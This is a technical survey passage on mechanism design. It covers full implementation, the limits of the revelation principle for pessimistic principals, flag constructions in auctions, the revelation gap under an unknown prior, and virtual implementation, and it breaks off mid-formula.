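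*Complexity of Strong Implementability* (Thielen and Krumke, 2009) proves a version for mechanisms with payments. Suppose a mechanism $M$ fully implements $f$, and let $\sigma$ be one of its pure-strategy equilibria. In the new mechanism, agent $i$ can report any type $r_i$, which the principal treats as the message $\sigma_i(r_i)$. The agent can also send any message of $M$ that no type sends in $\sigma_i$, which the principal leaves unchanged. Truthful reporting by all agents then reproduces $\sigma$.

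We can translate any equilibrium of the new mechanism into messages of $M$. Every message of $M$ is still available in the new mechanism, either as a type report or under its own name. So if an agent could gain by deviating from the translated strategies in $M$, the same deviation would have been profitable in the new mechanism. The translated strategies therefore form an equilibrium of $M$, and their outcome is $f$. This argument fails for an ordinary direct mechanism, which may have removed the message an agent would deviate to in $M$.

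The principle describes the form that a suitable mechanism can take, but one may not exist. Mookherjee and Reichelstein's test begins with an incentive-compatible direct mechanism $D$ that gives $f$ when everyone is honest. Let $\alpha$ be a bad equilibrium of $D$, in which type $t_i$ of each agent reports $\alpha_i(t_i)$. Give one agent $i$ an extra message $F$, called a flag, and let $D(F,r_{-i})$ be the outcome and payments that follow if he raises it while the others report $r_{-i}$. The flag eliminates $\alpha$ if some type of agent $i$ gains by raising it when the others follow $\alpha$,

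$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(D(F,\alpha_{-i}(t_{-i})),t)\mid t_i\big]\;>\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(D(\alpha(t)),t)\mid t_i\big]\quad\text{for some } t_i,$$

and no type gains by raising it when the others are honest,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(D(F,t_{-i}),t)\mid t_i\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(D(t),t)\mid t_i\big]\quad\text{for every } t_i.$$

Full implementation requires a direct mechanism in which, for each bad equilibrium, some flag can eliminate it in this way. The flag can differ between equilibria. This condition is also sufficient if the designer can use payments, but not without them.

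### Flags and counterflags in an auction

d’Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, in *Unique Implementation in Auctions and in Public Goods Problems*, illustrate a flag with a small first-price auction. Two buyers each value the object at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each may bid 0 or 2/3. A coin toss settles ties. In the good equilibrium, a buyer bids 2/3 if his value is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the seller earns 1/2 on average. In the bad one, both always bid 0 and she earns nothing. With two types and two bids, this is a direct mechanism in all but name.

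The seller can eliminate the bad equilibrium by letting a buyer raise a flag along with his bid. If he raises it, he receives 10 from the seller when his rival bids 0 and pays her 12 when his rival bids 2/3. Raising the flag would lose him 1 on average in the good equilibrium but earn him 10 in the bad one, so he would deviate from the bad one.

d’Aspremont and colleagues add that the flag introduces no new equilibrium, but that requires a further rule. If both buyers can raise flags and each flag pays according to the rival's bid alone, they can both bid 0 and both raise their flags every time. Neither would gain by changing his bid or lowering his flag, and the seller now loses 20.

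Mookherjee and Reichelstein deal with this problem by giving another agent a "counterflag". In the auction, only buyer 1 could have a flag, and buyer 2 could have a third message, the counterflag, which counts as a bid of 0. When buyer 2 sends it, buyer 1 pays 12 for a raised flag instead of receiving 10. Buyer 2 receives 1 if buyer 1 has raised his flag and pays 1 if he has not. Buyer 1 wants to raise his flag only if buyer 2 always makes an ordinary bid of 0, but buyer 2 would then switch to the counterflag, so the good equilibrium is the only one left in pure strategies.

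However, a bad equilibrium in mixed strategies also survives. Both buyers always bid 0, buyer 1 raises his flag half the time, and buyer 2 sends the counterflag with probability 5/11. Each buyer's side payments average zero, as does the seller's revenue. Thielen and Krumke's results cover only pure strategies. If the seller also counts mixed equilibria, her revenue guarantee from this design is still zero.

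d’Aspremont and colleagues have a stronger construction for buyers with independent types. A buyer may propose any schedule of side payments that depends on the others' bids, provided that it would lose him money on average in the good equilibrium. If a rival's bids occur with the wrong frequencies, some permitted schedule makes a profit, and doubling the schedule doubles the profit. The buyer then has no best reply, so there is no equilibrium of this kind. Every equilibrium gives the seller the same expected revenue as the good one, and because the argument depends only on frequencies, it covers mixed strategies too. In the small auction her guarantee becomes 1/2. But she has to promise to honor side payments of any size, and buyers have to believe her.

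Full implementation is also harder to check than partial implementation, for which checking the incentive constraints takes time polynomial in the number of type profiles. Thielen and Krumke's procedure for full implementation goes through every combination of pure reporting strategies, nearly ten million for two agents with five types each. They prove that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and conjecture that it is as hard as any problem that can be. With a single agent, linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time.

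### When extra messages cannot help

Palfrey and Srivastava also describe a bad equilibrium that no extra message can remove. Three voters choose between $a$ and $b$ by majority rule. Each prefers $b$ with probability $q$, independently of the others, where $q^2 > 1/2$ (for example, $q=0.8$). Voting honestly is a dominant strategy, but everyone always voting for $b$ is also an equilibrium, because no single vote then changes the result.

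To break this equilibrium, some voter who prefers $a$ would need a message that produces $a$ when the other two act like supporters of $b$. But if the others are honest, both support $b$ with probability 0.64, so the message would give him $a$ at least 64% of the time, compared with 36% for an honest vote. He would therefore send it when the others are honest too, and the good equilibrium would be lost.

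The voter cannot tell whether two votes for $b$ are sincere, but better information can help. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) gives an example in which full implementation is impossible until one agent receives a sufficiently accurate signal about the others' types.

Money would help as well. Suppose a voter could add a side bet to his vote for $b$ that pays him 1 if both others vote for $b$ and costs him 2 otherwise. The bet loses 0.08 on average when the others are honest, but earns 1 when they always vote for $b$. A lottery could also break the equilibrium. A message that gives $a$ a 10% chance when both others vote for $b$, and otherwise produces $b$, would attract a supporter of $a$ if the others always voted for $b$, but nobody would send it if they were honest. Palfrey and Srivastava's impossibility argument thus depends on a designer who can neither pay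 voters nor randomize. (Lotteries are also central to virtual implementation, in which the right outcome need only occur with probability close to one.)

Their own solution is to assume that agents never use weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This rules out a supporter of $a$ voting for $b$. They prove that with private values and at least three agents, a mechanism with extra messages can then make any incentive-compatible rule the only equilibrium outcome. The theorem also requires that no type be indifferent among all outcomes, that each type have a best and a worst outcome, and that any two types of an agent rank some pair of outcomes differently.

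The result does not carry over to common values, where an agent's payoff depends on the others' types as well as his own. Suppose all three voters want whichever option the majority's types favor. Voting for $b$ regardless of type is then no longer clearly a bad strategy, and every mechanism that implements the majority's choice also has an equilibrium in which the outcome is always $b$.

### Three properties behind the revelation principle

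Rubbini (2024), in *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations*, asks which theories of how agents play make a revelation principle possible. He calls such a theory a solution concept and shows that three properties are together sufficient:

- Outcome consequentialism: renaming the messages does not change the solutions.
- Separation invariance: if several types send the same message, the designer can add copies of it, so that each type sends a different one, without destroying the solution.
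- Independence of irrelevant actions: deleting messages that nobody sends in a solution does not destroy that solution.

The proof uses the properties one at a time. It starts with a mechanism and a solution that gives the right outcomes. It deletes the messages that nobody sends, adds copies of any message that several types share, and renames each message after the type that sends it. The result is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is a solution.

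Bayesian Nash equilibrium has all three properties if the designer needs only one good equilibrium, because removing options that nobody uses cannot give anyone a new reason to deviate. Cursed equilibrium, in which agents underestimate how much other people's actions depend on their private information, also has all three. The revelation principle therefore doesn't require agents to have correct expectations.

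Rationalizability allows an agent to hold any belief consistent with the others being rational. It lacks independence of irrelevant actions because an agent may choose his message thinking a rival might send $L$, even if the rival never does. In Rubbini's example, deleting $L$ makes that choice irrational, and no direct mechanism can reproduce the original outcomes.

Full implementation in Bayesian Nash equilibrium lacks this property. The designer cares about the whole set of equilibria, and deleting an unused message can enlarge that set. In Palfrey and Srivastava's first example, agent 2 does not send $N$ in the honest equilibrium, but deleting $N$ brings back the equilibrium in which agent 1 always says "choosy". A principal who judges mechanisms by their guarantee has the same problem, because an added equilibrium may be worse for her than all the others.

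Rubbini also characterizes the rules that a direct mechanism can fully implement in pure strategies. The rule must be incentive-compatible, and whenever the agents' lies change the outcome, some type of some agent must gain by switching to another report. (Rubbini prints this condition as a weak inequality, but it must be strict, because every rule would satisfy the weak version.) The agent who upsets a bad equilibrium can therefore use only the outcomes that the rule already assigns to type reports, whereas a designer can assign any outcome to a flag. With three buyers, a second-price auction with a small reserve price meets Rubbini's condition, but one without a reserve price does not.

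## What the principal must assume for the principle to hold

A principal who expects the agents to play the equilibrium she likes best can limit her search to direct mechanisms. A principal who judges mechanisms by their worst equilibrium payoff can't, because a direct mechanism may lack the messages that ruled out a bad equilibrium in the original mechanism. She could also compromise between these two attitudes, for instance by taking the midpoint between her best and worst equilibrium payoffs or by subtracting a safety margin from the best one. In November 2026, Whitmeyer proved that direct mechanisms serve the principal as well as any others in every environment only if she assumes that the agents will play her favorite equilibrium, which rules out all such compromises.

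### Scoring a set of equilibrium payoffs

The principal in Whitmeyer's model looks at $S(M)$, the set of payoffs she might get from the equilibria of a mechanism $M$, and gives the mechanism a score $\mathcal V(S(M))$. The score has to meet two conditions:

- It lies between the worst and the best payoff in the set. If every equilibrium pays her the same, the score is that payoff.
- It is continuous, so a small change in the set changes the score only slightly. Two sets are close if every payoff in either one is close to some payoff in the other.

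The guarantee is the score $\mathcal V(S)=\min S$, and a full optimist uses $\mathcal V(S)=\max S$. The midpoint of the two also qualifies. The average of all the payoffs does not, because it isn't continuous. Adding the payoff 0.001 to the set $\{0,1\}$ barely changes the set, but it lowers the average from 1/2 to about 1/3.

An environment consists of the agents, their types, the prior, the possible outcomes and everyone's payoffs. Let $D$ range over incentive-compatible direct mechanisms and $M$ over all finite mechanisms. Whitmeyer's theorem is

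$$\sup_{D}\mathcal V(S(D))=\sup_{M}\mathcal V(S(M))\ \text{ in every environment}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathcal V(S)=\max S\ \text{ for every } S.$$

The standard revelation principle gives the implication from right to left. An optimist takes the best equilibrium of $M$ and builds the direct version from it. Truthful reporting then gives her the same payoff, and any additional equilibria can only raise the maximum. Whitmeyer proves the converse by constructing, for every other score, an environment in which direct mechanisms do strictly worse.

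### Two agents who want to coordinate

The simplest case has two agents, whose types are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. An outcome is a pair of symbols, each 0, 1 or $C$. In the direct mechanism $D^0$, both agents report their types and the outcome is the pair of reports, so $C$ never occurs.

Each agent wants to do what the other does. Both agents get 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if exactly one lies. The principal gets 1 if both are honest, 0 if both lie, and −1/2 if exactly one does. Each cell of the table lists the payoffs of agent 1, agent 2 and the principal.

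| | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is honest | 0, 0, **1** | −1, −1, **−1/2** |
| Agent 1 lies | −1, −1, **−1/2** | 0, 0, **0** |

Honesty by both is an equilibrium, since an agent who lied alone would lose 1. Lying by both is an equilibrium for the same reason. In every remaining equilibrium, each agent is honest half the time, averaged over his two types. He might toss a coin, or he might report 0 whatever his type. The other agent then expects −1/2 from honesty and from lying, so any report is a best reply. The principal's expected payoff in these equilibria is

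$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)=0.$$

The set of equilibrium payoffs is therefore $\{0,1\}$. An optimistic principal scores $D^0$ at 1 and a principal who uses the midpoint scores it at 1/2, but its guarantee is 0.

Now suppose each agent can send $C$ instead of a type, and the outcome is again the pair of messages. Whitmeyer calls this mechanism $M^+$. The principal gets 0 whenever an agent sends $C$, and each agent's payoffs are as follows.

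| What the agent does | The other is honest | The other lies | The other sends $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lies | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sends $C$ | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

Sending $C$ is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so no agent lies in any equilibrium. If the other agent is honest or sends $C$, honesty is better than $C$. Therefore, in the only equilibrium of $M^+$, both agents are honest and the principal's payoff is 1. Neither agent sends $C$ in this equilibrium, but having it available eliminates all the other equilibria.

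Palfrey and Srivastava's extra message and the counterflag in the small auction both left bad equilibria in mixed strategies. That can't happen here, because each step removes messages that are strictly worse than another message whatever the other agent does, and no agent sends such a message even in a mixed strategy. Every score that meets Whitmeyer's conditions gives $M^+$ the value 1, the most the principal can get from any outcome.

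### Why two reports are too few

A direct mechanism cannot assign an outcome that contains $C$ to any combination of reports, even a suspicious one, and still give the principal an average payoff of 1. At each pair of types, only the outcome that matches the types gives her 1, so she needs the right outcome at all four pairs. These four outcomes are all different. Each agent has only two reports, which make four combinations, so each combination must produce one of the four outcomes. The mechanism must therefore be $D^0$, except perhaps with the reports renamed, and it has the equilibria that give her 0.

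Settling for slightly less than 1 in return for a better worst case doesn't help her either. An agent who deviates alone from the lying equilibrium loses 1, so a small change to the outcome rule cannot make the deviation profitable. Whitmeyer shows that any direct mechanism whose best equilibrium pays close to 1 has a set of payoffs close to $\{0,1\}$, and hence a score close to $\mathcal V(\{0,1\})$. In all other direct mechanisms, the best payoff, and therefore the score, is at least some fixed amount below 1. If $\mathcal V(\{0,1\})<1$, every direct mechanism, including those in which honesty is not an equilibrium, falls short of $M^+$ by at least some fixed amount.

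Whitmeyer extends the example to any finite set of payoffs, because a score might equal the maximum on every set of two payoffs and fall short of it only on larger sets. For payoffs of 1, 1/2 and 0, each agent has three types, arranged in a circle, and can report a type zero, one or two places ahead of his own. He loses the square of the difference between his shift and the other agent's. If both use the same shift, the principal gets 1 for a shift of zero, 1/2 for one and 0 for two. In the mixed equilibria, each agent divides his reports evenly between two neighboring shifts. If the principal gets 1/4 when one agent's shift is zero and the other's is one, and −1/4 when one agent's is one and the other's is two, the mixed equilibria give her 1/2 and 0, which are already in the set.

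In these examples an agent cares whether the other is lying, so his payoff depends on the other's type. The result doesn't need this dependence, because Whitmeyer has a second version with private values. Each agent now compares his own shift with the other's report, and type 0 is much more common than the rest. A type-0 agent's report equals his shift, so the agents face nearly the same coordination problem as before. With two types, $C$ still eliminates every equilibrium except honesty as long as type 1 has probability below 1/5. The converse therefore holds even if we consider only environments with private values and independent types, the standard assumptions in auction theory.

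### Every environment and a particular one

The theorem concerns what a principal can rely on before she knows which environment she will face. It does not settle whether a pessimist loses anything in a given class of problems, and sometimes she loses nothing. With three buyers whose values are uniform, Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, which also removes the bad equilibria. A pessimist and an optimist would both choose this direct mechanism and expect revenue of 17/32. More generally, Whitmeyer shows that the choice of score hardly matters if types are independent, values are private and the principal can use payments of any size.

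The construction also requires the score to be a function of the payoffs alone. Suppose a principal believes that agents will be honest whenever honesty is an equilibrium of a direct mechanism, perhaps because it is the obvious thing to do. She would value $D^0$ at 1, but she might value an indirect mechanism with the same set of payoffs at 0 because its agents have no obvious equilibrium to settle on. Her score would then not be a function of $S(M)$. She can still use the revelation principle, since the honest equilibrium of some direct mechanism matches the best equilibrium of any other mechanism. But she now relies on an empirical assumption about how people behave when asked for their type, instead of optimism about equilibria in general.

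### Recommending actions

In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) asks the same question about a principal who cannot change the rules of a game but can send each player a private signal before the player acts. A direct device sends only recommended actions, and it is obedient if following the recommendations is an equilibrium. Under the obedience principle, the counterpart of the revelation principle, the principal needs only obedient direct devices.

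If the players are uncertain about something that affects their payoffs, the principle holds only for the maximum, as with mechanisms. Whitmeyer's example again has two agents, each with two actions, one of which is his target. One agent is the leader and the other is the follower (this report's terms), and each agent is equally likely to be the leader. The agents learn their targets and roles only if the device informs them.

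| | Leader | Follower | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose their targets | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the follower misses his target | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Only the leader misses his target | −1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Both miss their targets | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the device recommends the targets but doesn't reveal the roles. Each agent then averages over being the leader and being the follower. He expects 0 if both obey or both disobey, and −1 if only one obeys, which are the payoffs in $D^0$. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to disobey, which gives the principal 0. If the device also announces who the leader is, the leader chooses his target whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers his own target, so obedience is the only equilibrium. A direct device cannot make this announcement, because it has only two signals for each agent and must use both to indicate his target.

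With complete information, when the players already know everything that affects their payoffs, a device can only help them coordinate, and a pessimistic principal loses nothing by using direct devices. If the other players ignore their signals, a player learns nothing useful from his own and can ignore it too. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium under every device, so no device can raise the principal's guarantee above her worst Nash payoff. A direct device can match that payoff by drawing each player's recommendation independently, with the probabilities used in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for her. These recommendations carry no information, so the equilibrium payoffs under this device are exactly the Nash payoffs of the original game.

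Players can fall back on ignoring their signals here because the game is fixed. This fallback can fail when the signals carry information about payoffs, because a player may want to use his own signal even if nobody else does. And a principal who designs a mechanism chooses the game, so no set of equilibria is common to all her options. But a one-agent model can have its own fallback. Iakovlev finds that every full-commitment mechanism in his model has an uninformative equilibrium, so the principal's guarantee is no higher than if she had received no information.

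Whitmeyer also determines which scores between the minimum and the maximum work under complete information, assuming that a score never falls when the principal's payoff rises at every combination of actions. They are the scores of the form

$$\mathcal V(S)=\max\{\min S,\;h(\max S)\},$$

where $h$ is continuous and increasing and $h(b)$ is never more than $b$. (It may be $-\infty$, which gives the minimum.) One example is the best payoff minus a fixed safety margin, or the worst payoff if that is higher. The midpoint is not of this form.

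To see how the midpoint fails, consider a game that Whitmeyer takes from Indrajit Ray, in which two players each choose $x$ or $y$.

| | Player 2 chooses $x$ | Player 2 chooses $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses $x$ | 4/3, 4/3 | 7, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses $y$ | 2, 7 | 5, 5 |

A player prefers $x$ if the other chooses $x$ with probability below 3/4, and prefers $y$ if that probability is higher. A direct device recommends $x$ to both players with probability 1/8, and otherwise recommends $x$ to one and $y$ to the other, with probability 7/16 each way. A player who hears $x$ believes that the other heard $x$ with probability 2/9. If the other obeys, the player prefers $x$. If the other does the opposite of what the device recommends, the other chooses $x$ with probability 7/9, so the player prefers $y$. A player who hears $y$ knows that the other heard $x$, and therefore prefers $y$ if the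 other obeys and $x$ if the other disobeys. Obedience and disobedience are thus both equilibria, and under disobedience both players choose $y$ with probability 1/8.

An indirect device with three signals for each player can reproduce the obedient behavior. In none of its equilibria do both players choose $y$ more than one time in sixteen, so none reproduces the disobedient behavior. Whitmeyer adds a third player, whose choices make the principal's payoff depend on how the first two behave. We can set that payoff to 1 for the obedient pattern, −1 for the disobedient pattern, and 0 for everything else that can happen under the indirect device. The indirect device then has payoffs $\{0,1\}$, so the midpoint between its best and worst payoffs is 1/2. A direct device whose best payoff is near 1 also has an equilibrium that pays close to −1, so its midpoint is near 0. A direct device with a lower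 best payoff has a midpoint below 1/2, because its worst payoff is at most 0. But even the indirect device guarantees a pessimistic principal no more than 0, the Nash payoff.

### When the principal does not know the prior

The principal may worry about whether she knows the prior, as well as about which equilibrium the agents will play. She needs to know the prior to build the direct version of a mechanism, as the first-price auction showed.

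Whitmeyer studies a principal who knows only that the prior belongs to some set $\mathcal P$, while the agents know the exact prior. She scores the equilibria under each prior as before, then combines the scores across priors with a second function, which is also continuous and takes a value between the lowest and highest scores. A direct mechanism still asks only for types, and honest reporting must be an equilibrium under every prior in $\mathcal P$.

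For direct mechanisms to be enough, an agent's type must lead him to the same beliefs about the other agents' types under every prior in the set. Whitmeyer calls this condition common interim beliefs and imposes it on every agent with at least two types. Without it, there are payoffs for which some type prefers honesty under one prior and lying under another. The condition is very demanding, because if at least two agents have at least two types each, the principal must know the prior. If agent $i$'s beliefs are the same under priors $p$ and $q$, the ratio $p(t)/q(t)$ can depend only on his own type $t_i$. If the same is true of agent $j$, the ratio can depend only on $t_j$. The ratio must then be constant, and since both priors add up to 1, they are identical.

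Even when the condition holds, direct mechanisms are enough in every environment only if both functions are the maximum, meaning that the principal assumes the most favorable prior and the most favorable equilibrium. These numbers fit Whitmeyer's example. Agent 2 is of type 0 with probability 0.8 under one prior and 0.2 under the other. The outcome is 0 or 1. The principal and agent 1 each get 1 if the outcome matches agent 2's type and 0 otherwise, but agent 2 always prefers outcome 0. Agent 1 has only one type but knows the prior.

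If the principal lets agent 1 choose the outcome, he picks the one that matches agent 2's more likely type, and she gets 0.8 under either prior. In a direct mechanism, agent 1 has nothing to report, and agent 2's report cannot affect the outcome, because both of his types would choose whichever report led to outcome 0 more often. The mechanism can therefore only choose outcome 0 with a fixed probability $q$. This gives her $0.2+0.6q$ under one prior and $0.8-0.6q$ under the other, and the lower of these is never more than 0.5. She loses out because a direct mechanism gives agent 1 no way to report which type is more likely. Multiple equilibria play no part in this loss, since agent 1's choice is unique under each prior.

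Whitmeyer finds that the original equivalence returns if each agent reports the prior along with his type. The principal must still be optimistic about which equilibrium the agents play, but she can treat uncertainty about the prior in any way that never penalizes higher payoffs, including by assuming the worst prior. *Pricing with an Informed Buyer* (2026) applies the idea to a seller who knows neither the buyer's value nor the distribution it comes from. The buyer reports the distribution, and the price depends on her report and on an independent sample from the true distribution. Neither side has seen the sample when she reports. She picks the report that minimizes her expected payment, so the seller can make the price respond to a distribution he doesn't know.

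### The revelation gap

Computer scientists have measured how much a designer loses by asking only for types when she doesn't know the prior. Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design*, introduced the revelation gap for this purpose. The version in Hartline (2026), *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, starts from a benchmark, the most a designer could achieve if she knew the prior. For each mechanism, it takes the share of this benchmark that the mechanism secures in every equilibrium under the least favorable prior. If $\rho_{\text{direct}}$ and $\rho_{\text{all}}$ are the highest shares that direct mechanisms and all mechanisms can secure, the gap is

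$$1-\frac{\rho_{\text{direct}}}{\rho_{\text{all}}}.$$

| Problem | Direct mechanisms | All mechanisms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between one seller and one buyer | 0 | at least 0.5 | 1 |
| Giving an object to the buyer who values it most, when budgets are limited | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| Setting a price from one sample of the buyer's distribution | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.16 to 0.31 |

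In the trading problem, the designer wants to maximize the gains from trade without subsidizing it. She can secure half the benchmark by tossing a coin to decide which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer uses what he knows about the other trader's distribution, so the designer does not need to learn it.

A direct mechanism cannot guarantee any positive minimum probability of trade. If honesty is to be an equilibrium under every prior, it must be one even when each trader is certain of the other's value, so it must be a dominant strategy. Suppose trade happens with probability at least $\rho>0$ whenever the buyer's value $v$ exceeds the seller's cost $c$, and consider a pair of values at which the probability is exactly $\rho$. The buyer could claim a value just above $c$ and still trade with probability at least $\rho$ at a price close to $c$, so honesty must give him at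 least $\rho(v-c)$. The seller could claim a cost just below $v$, so honesty must give him at least $\rho(v-c)$ too. Together they must get at least $2\rho(v-c)$, but trade at this pair creates only $\rho(v-c)$, so no such mechanism exists.

*Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021) studies a seller who has one random draw $s$ from the buyer's value distribution, which satisfies a standard regularity condition (a monotone hazard rate). The buyer must accept or reject a price of $0.824s$ before she sees $s$. She accepts if her value is at least 0.824 times the average draw, so the threshold depends on her knowledge of the distribution. This mechanism guarantees at least 77.2% of the optimal revenue, while no rule that only turns the sample into a price can guarantee more than 64.8%.

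These gaps exist only because a direct mechanism is not allowed to ask for the prior. Hartline points out that a designer with several agents could ask all of them for it and cross-check their answers, which in some problems would achieve the full benchmark. Hartline treats such results as a sign that the model allows too much. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, are also skeptical of mechanisms that ask for so much, because they doubt that people could express everything they know and believe in the mechanism's abstract language, or would play it as the designer intended. Richer reports thus restore the revelation principle in theory, but they remove much of the simplicity that made direct mechanisms attractive.

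Brooks and Du look for mechanisms with the highest payoff in the worst case over both the agents' information and their equilibrium. They use the ordinary revelation principle only to find the best a designer could do when the agents' information is known and she gets her preferred equilibrium. To compute the worst case for a given mechanism, they use the obedience principle. An adversary chooses the agents' information and equilibrium to hurt the designer, and he can limit himself to recommending actions because he always gets the equilibrium he wants. The obedience principle makes each mechanism easier to evaluate, but it does not reduce the designer's search to mechanisms that ask for types.

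### A bound for agents who avoid dominated strategies

A pessimistic principal may also doubt that the agents will reach an equilibrium. Yamashita (2014), in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*, assumes only that agents avoid weakly dominated messages, and judges a mechanism by its expected performance when they choose the remaining messages that are worst for the principal. The best mechanism may need more messages than there are types, so the revelation principle does not apply, but Yamashita proves a related result about how well any mechanism can perform.

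With private values between 0 and 1, let $q_i(v)$ be the amount agent $i$ receives when the values are $v$, and let $p_i(v)$ be his payment. No finite mechanism that lets agents opt out can guarantee more than the best direct rule $(q,p)$ achieves under honest reporting, subject to

$$v_iq_i(v)-p_i(v)\;\ge\;\int_0^{v_i}q_i(\tilde v_i,v_{-i})\,d\tilde v_i\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ and } v.$$

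The constraint means that an agent cannot gain by slightly understating his value, whatever the others do. To derive it, Yamashita works upward through the possible values, starting with the message for opting out. At each step, the agent has an undominated message that is at least as good for him, whatever the others send, as the message chosen for the next lower group of values. The chosen messages define a direct rule that satisfies the constraint. Because they are all undominated, the rule does at least as well as the original mechanism in its worst case.

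In some standard problems, a direct mechanism reaches the bound. For two buyers with independent uniform values, the bound on revenue is 5/12, and a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 attains it, or strictly, finite versions of the auction approach it as the bids get finer. The same auction guarantees only 0.375 if we count all Bayesian Nash equilibria. In the worst of them, one buyer bids 1 whenever his value is at least 1/2, and the other never bids more than 1/2. Honest bidding weakly dominates both strategies. For one seller and one buyer with uniform values, a posted price of 1/2 achieves the highest guaranteed gains from trade, 1/8. In both cases, a pessimist of Yamashita's kind loses nothing by using only direct mechanisms.

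Yamashita extends the bound to buyers whose values depend on each other's information. A second-price auction with a reserve can again be optimal, but the buyers now report values rather than types. A buyer who knows only that the object is worth between 1 and 2 to him may reasonably bid anything in that range, so the seller's guarantee has to allow for the lowest bid.

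## Getting close to a direct mechanism's outcome in every equilibrium

A pessimistic principal may need extra messages to remove a bad equilibrium. If she accepts a small chance of an outcome she did not intend, the problem becomes much easier. A rule $f$ is virtually implementable if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some mechanism fully implements a rule $f^\varepsilon$ with

$$\big|f^\varepsilon(S\mid t)-f(S\mid t)\big|<\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every set of outcomes } S \text{ and type profile } t,$$

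where $f(S\mid t)$ is the probability that $f$ gives an outcome in $S$. The mechanism can change with $\varepsilon$, and there may be none that achieves $f$ itself. If the principal's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $f$ is worth $v$ to her, she can obtain a guarantee of at least $v-\varepsilon$.

### Lotteries that reveal preferences

Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988 and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen in 1991 introduced the idea for settings where the agents know each other's preferences but the principal does not. Suppose she wants outcome $a$ in state $s$ but not in state $s'$. The messages that lead to $a$ in $s$ are still an equilibrium in $s'$ unless some agent now gains by deviating. That agent must prefer some outcome to $a$ in $s'$ that he did not prefer to $a$ in $s$. If everyone likes $a$ best in both states, no such agent exists, and exact full implementation is impossible.

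Now suppose that agent 1 prefers $b$ to $c$ in $s$ and $c$ to $b$ in $s'$, and that in $s$ the principal aims for a lottery with a 98% chance of $a$ and a 1% chance each of $b$ and $c$. The principal can offer agent 1 the option of replacing the 1% chance of $b$ with another 1% chance of $c$, which he will accept only in $s'$. Maskin and Sjostrom give the general theorem. The principal can virtually implement any rule that depends only on the agents' preferences if there are at least three agents and finitely many alternatives, and if every agent maximizes expected utility and none is indifferent among all the alternatives.

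Choices between lotteries also reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose one type values $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the alternatives in the same order, but the first type prefers $b$ to a coin toss between $a$ and $c$, and the second prefers the coin toss. If the principal offers this choice with probability 1% and uses the answer for nothing else, each type will choose honestly.

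Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, prove that such a menu exists whenever an agent's types all have different preferences over lotteries and none is indifferent among all the alternatives. One way to build it is to subtract from each type's utilities their average, which gives a vector $w(t)$ whose entries add up to zero. The menu's lottery for type $r$ starts from equal chances and adds $\eta\,w(r)/\|w(r)\|$, where $\eta$ is a small number. Compared with equal chances, this lottery gives type $t$ an extra

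$$\eta\,\frac{w(t)\cdot w(r)}{\|w(r)\|}=\eta\,\|w(t)\|\cos\angle\big(w(t),w(r)\big),$$

which is largest when $r=t$.

In 1992 Abreu and Matsushima used menus like these in a finite mechanism that relies only on agents not sending strictly dominated messages. In the version for private information, each agent reports his type many times. With a small probability, the principal uses an agent's initial report to choose his lottery from the menu. Otherwise the principal draws one of the later rounds at random and applies the desired rule to that round's reports. The agents who are first to contradict their own initial reports pay a small fine. Agents also pay a still smaller fine for every contradiction, which breaks ties.

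The menu makes the first report honest, as long as the fines are smaller than what the agent would lose by lying in it. If the rule is incentive-compatible, lying in the next round can help an agent only if others may lie in that round too, and then honesty would spare him the larger fine. So nobody lies in that round, and the same reasoning applies to each later round. With more rounds, each report has less influence on the outcome, so the fines can be smaller, but the agents need more steps of reasoning about each other.

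### Telling types apart

With private information, a rule $f$ must still be incentive-compatible. Expected payoffs change continuously with the rule, so if every approximation $f^\varepsilon$ is incentive-compatible, then $f$ is too. A rule that is not incentive-compatible can be approximated only when the population is large. The mechanism in Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz's *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) usually runs a rule on which each of $n$ agents has little influence, and occasionally runs one that rewards honesty. The error is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, which shrinks as agents are added, but it cannot be made arbitrarily small for a fixed group.

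Full implementation also requires that types the rule treats differently can be told apart. Abreu and Matsushima call their version of this requirement measurability. To check it, we first group the types of each agent that have the same preferences over lotteries when they know nothing about the others' types. We then split a group if its members have different preferences over lotteries that depend on the other agents' groups, and repeat until no group splits. The rule is measurable if it never treats types in the same final group differently.

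Serrano and Vohra use a different requirement, virtual monotonicity. Let $\alpha$ be a way of misreporting that changes the outcome of $f$. There must be an agent $i$, an incentive-compatible rule $x$ and a rule $y$ that ignores agent $i$'s report, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(y(\alpha(t)),t)\mid t_i\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(x(\alpha(t)),t)\mid t_i\big]\quad\text{for some } t_i,$$

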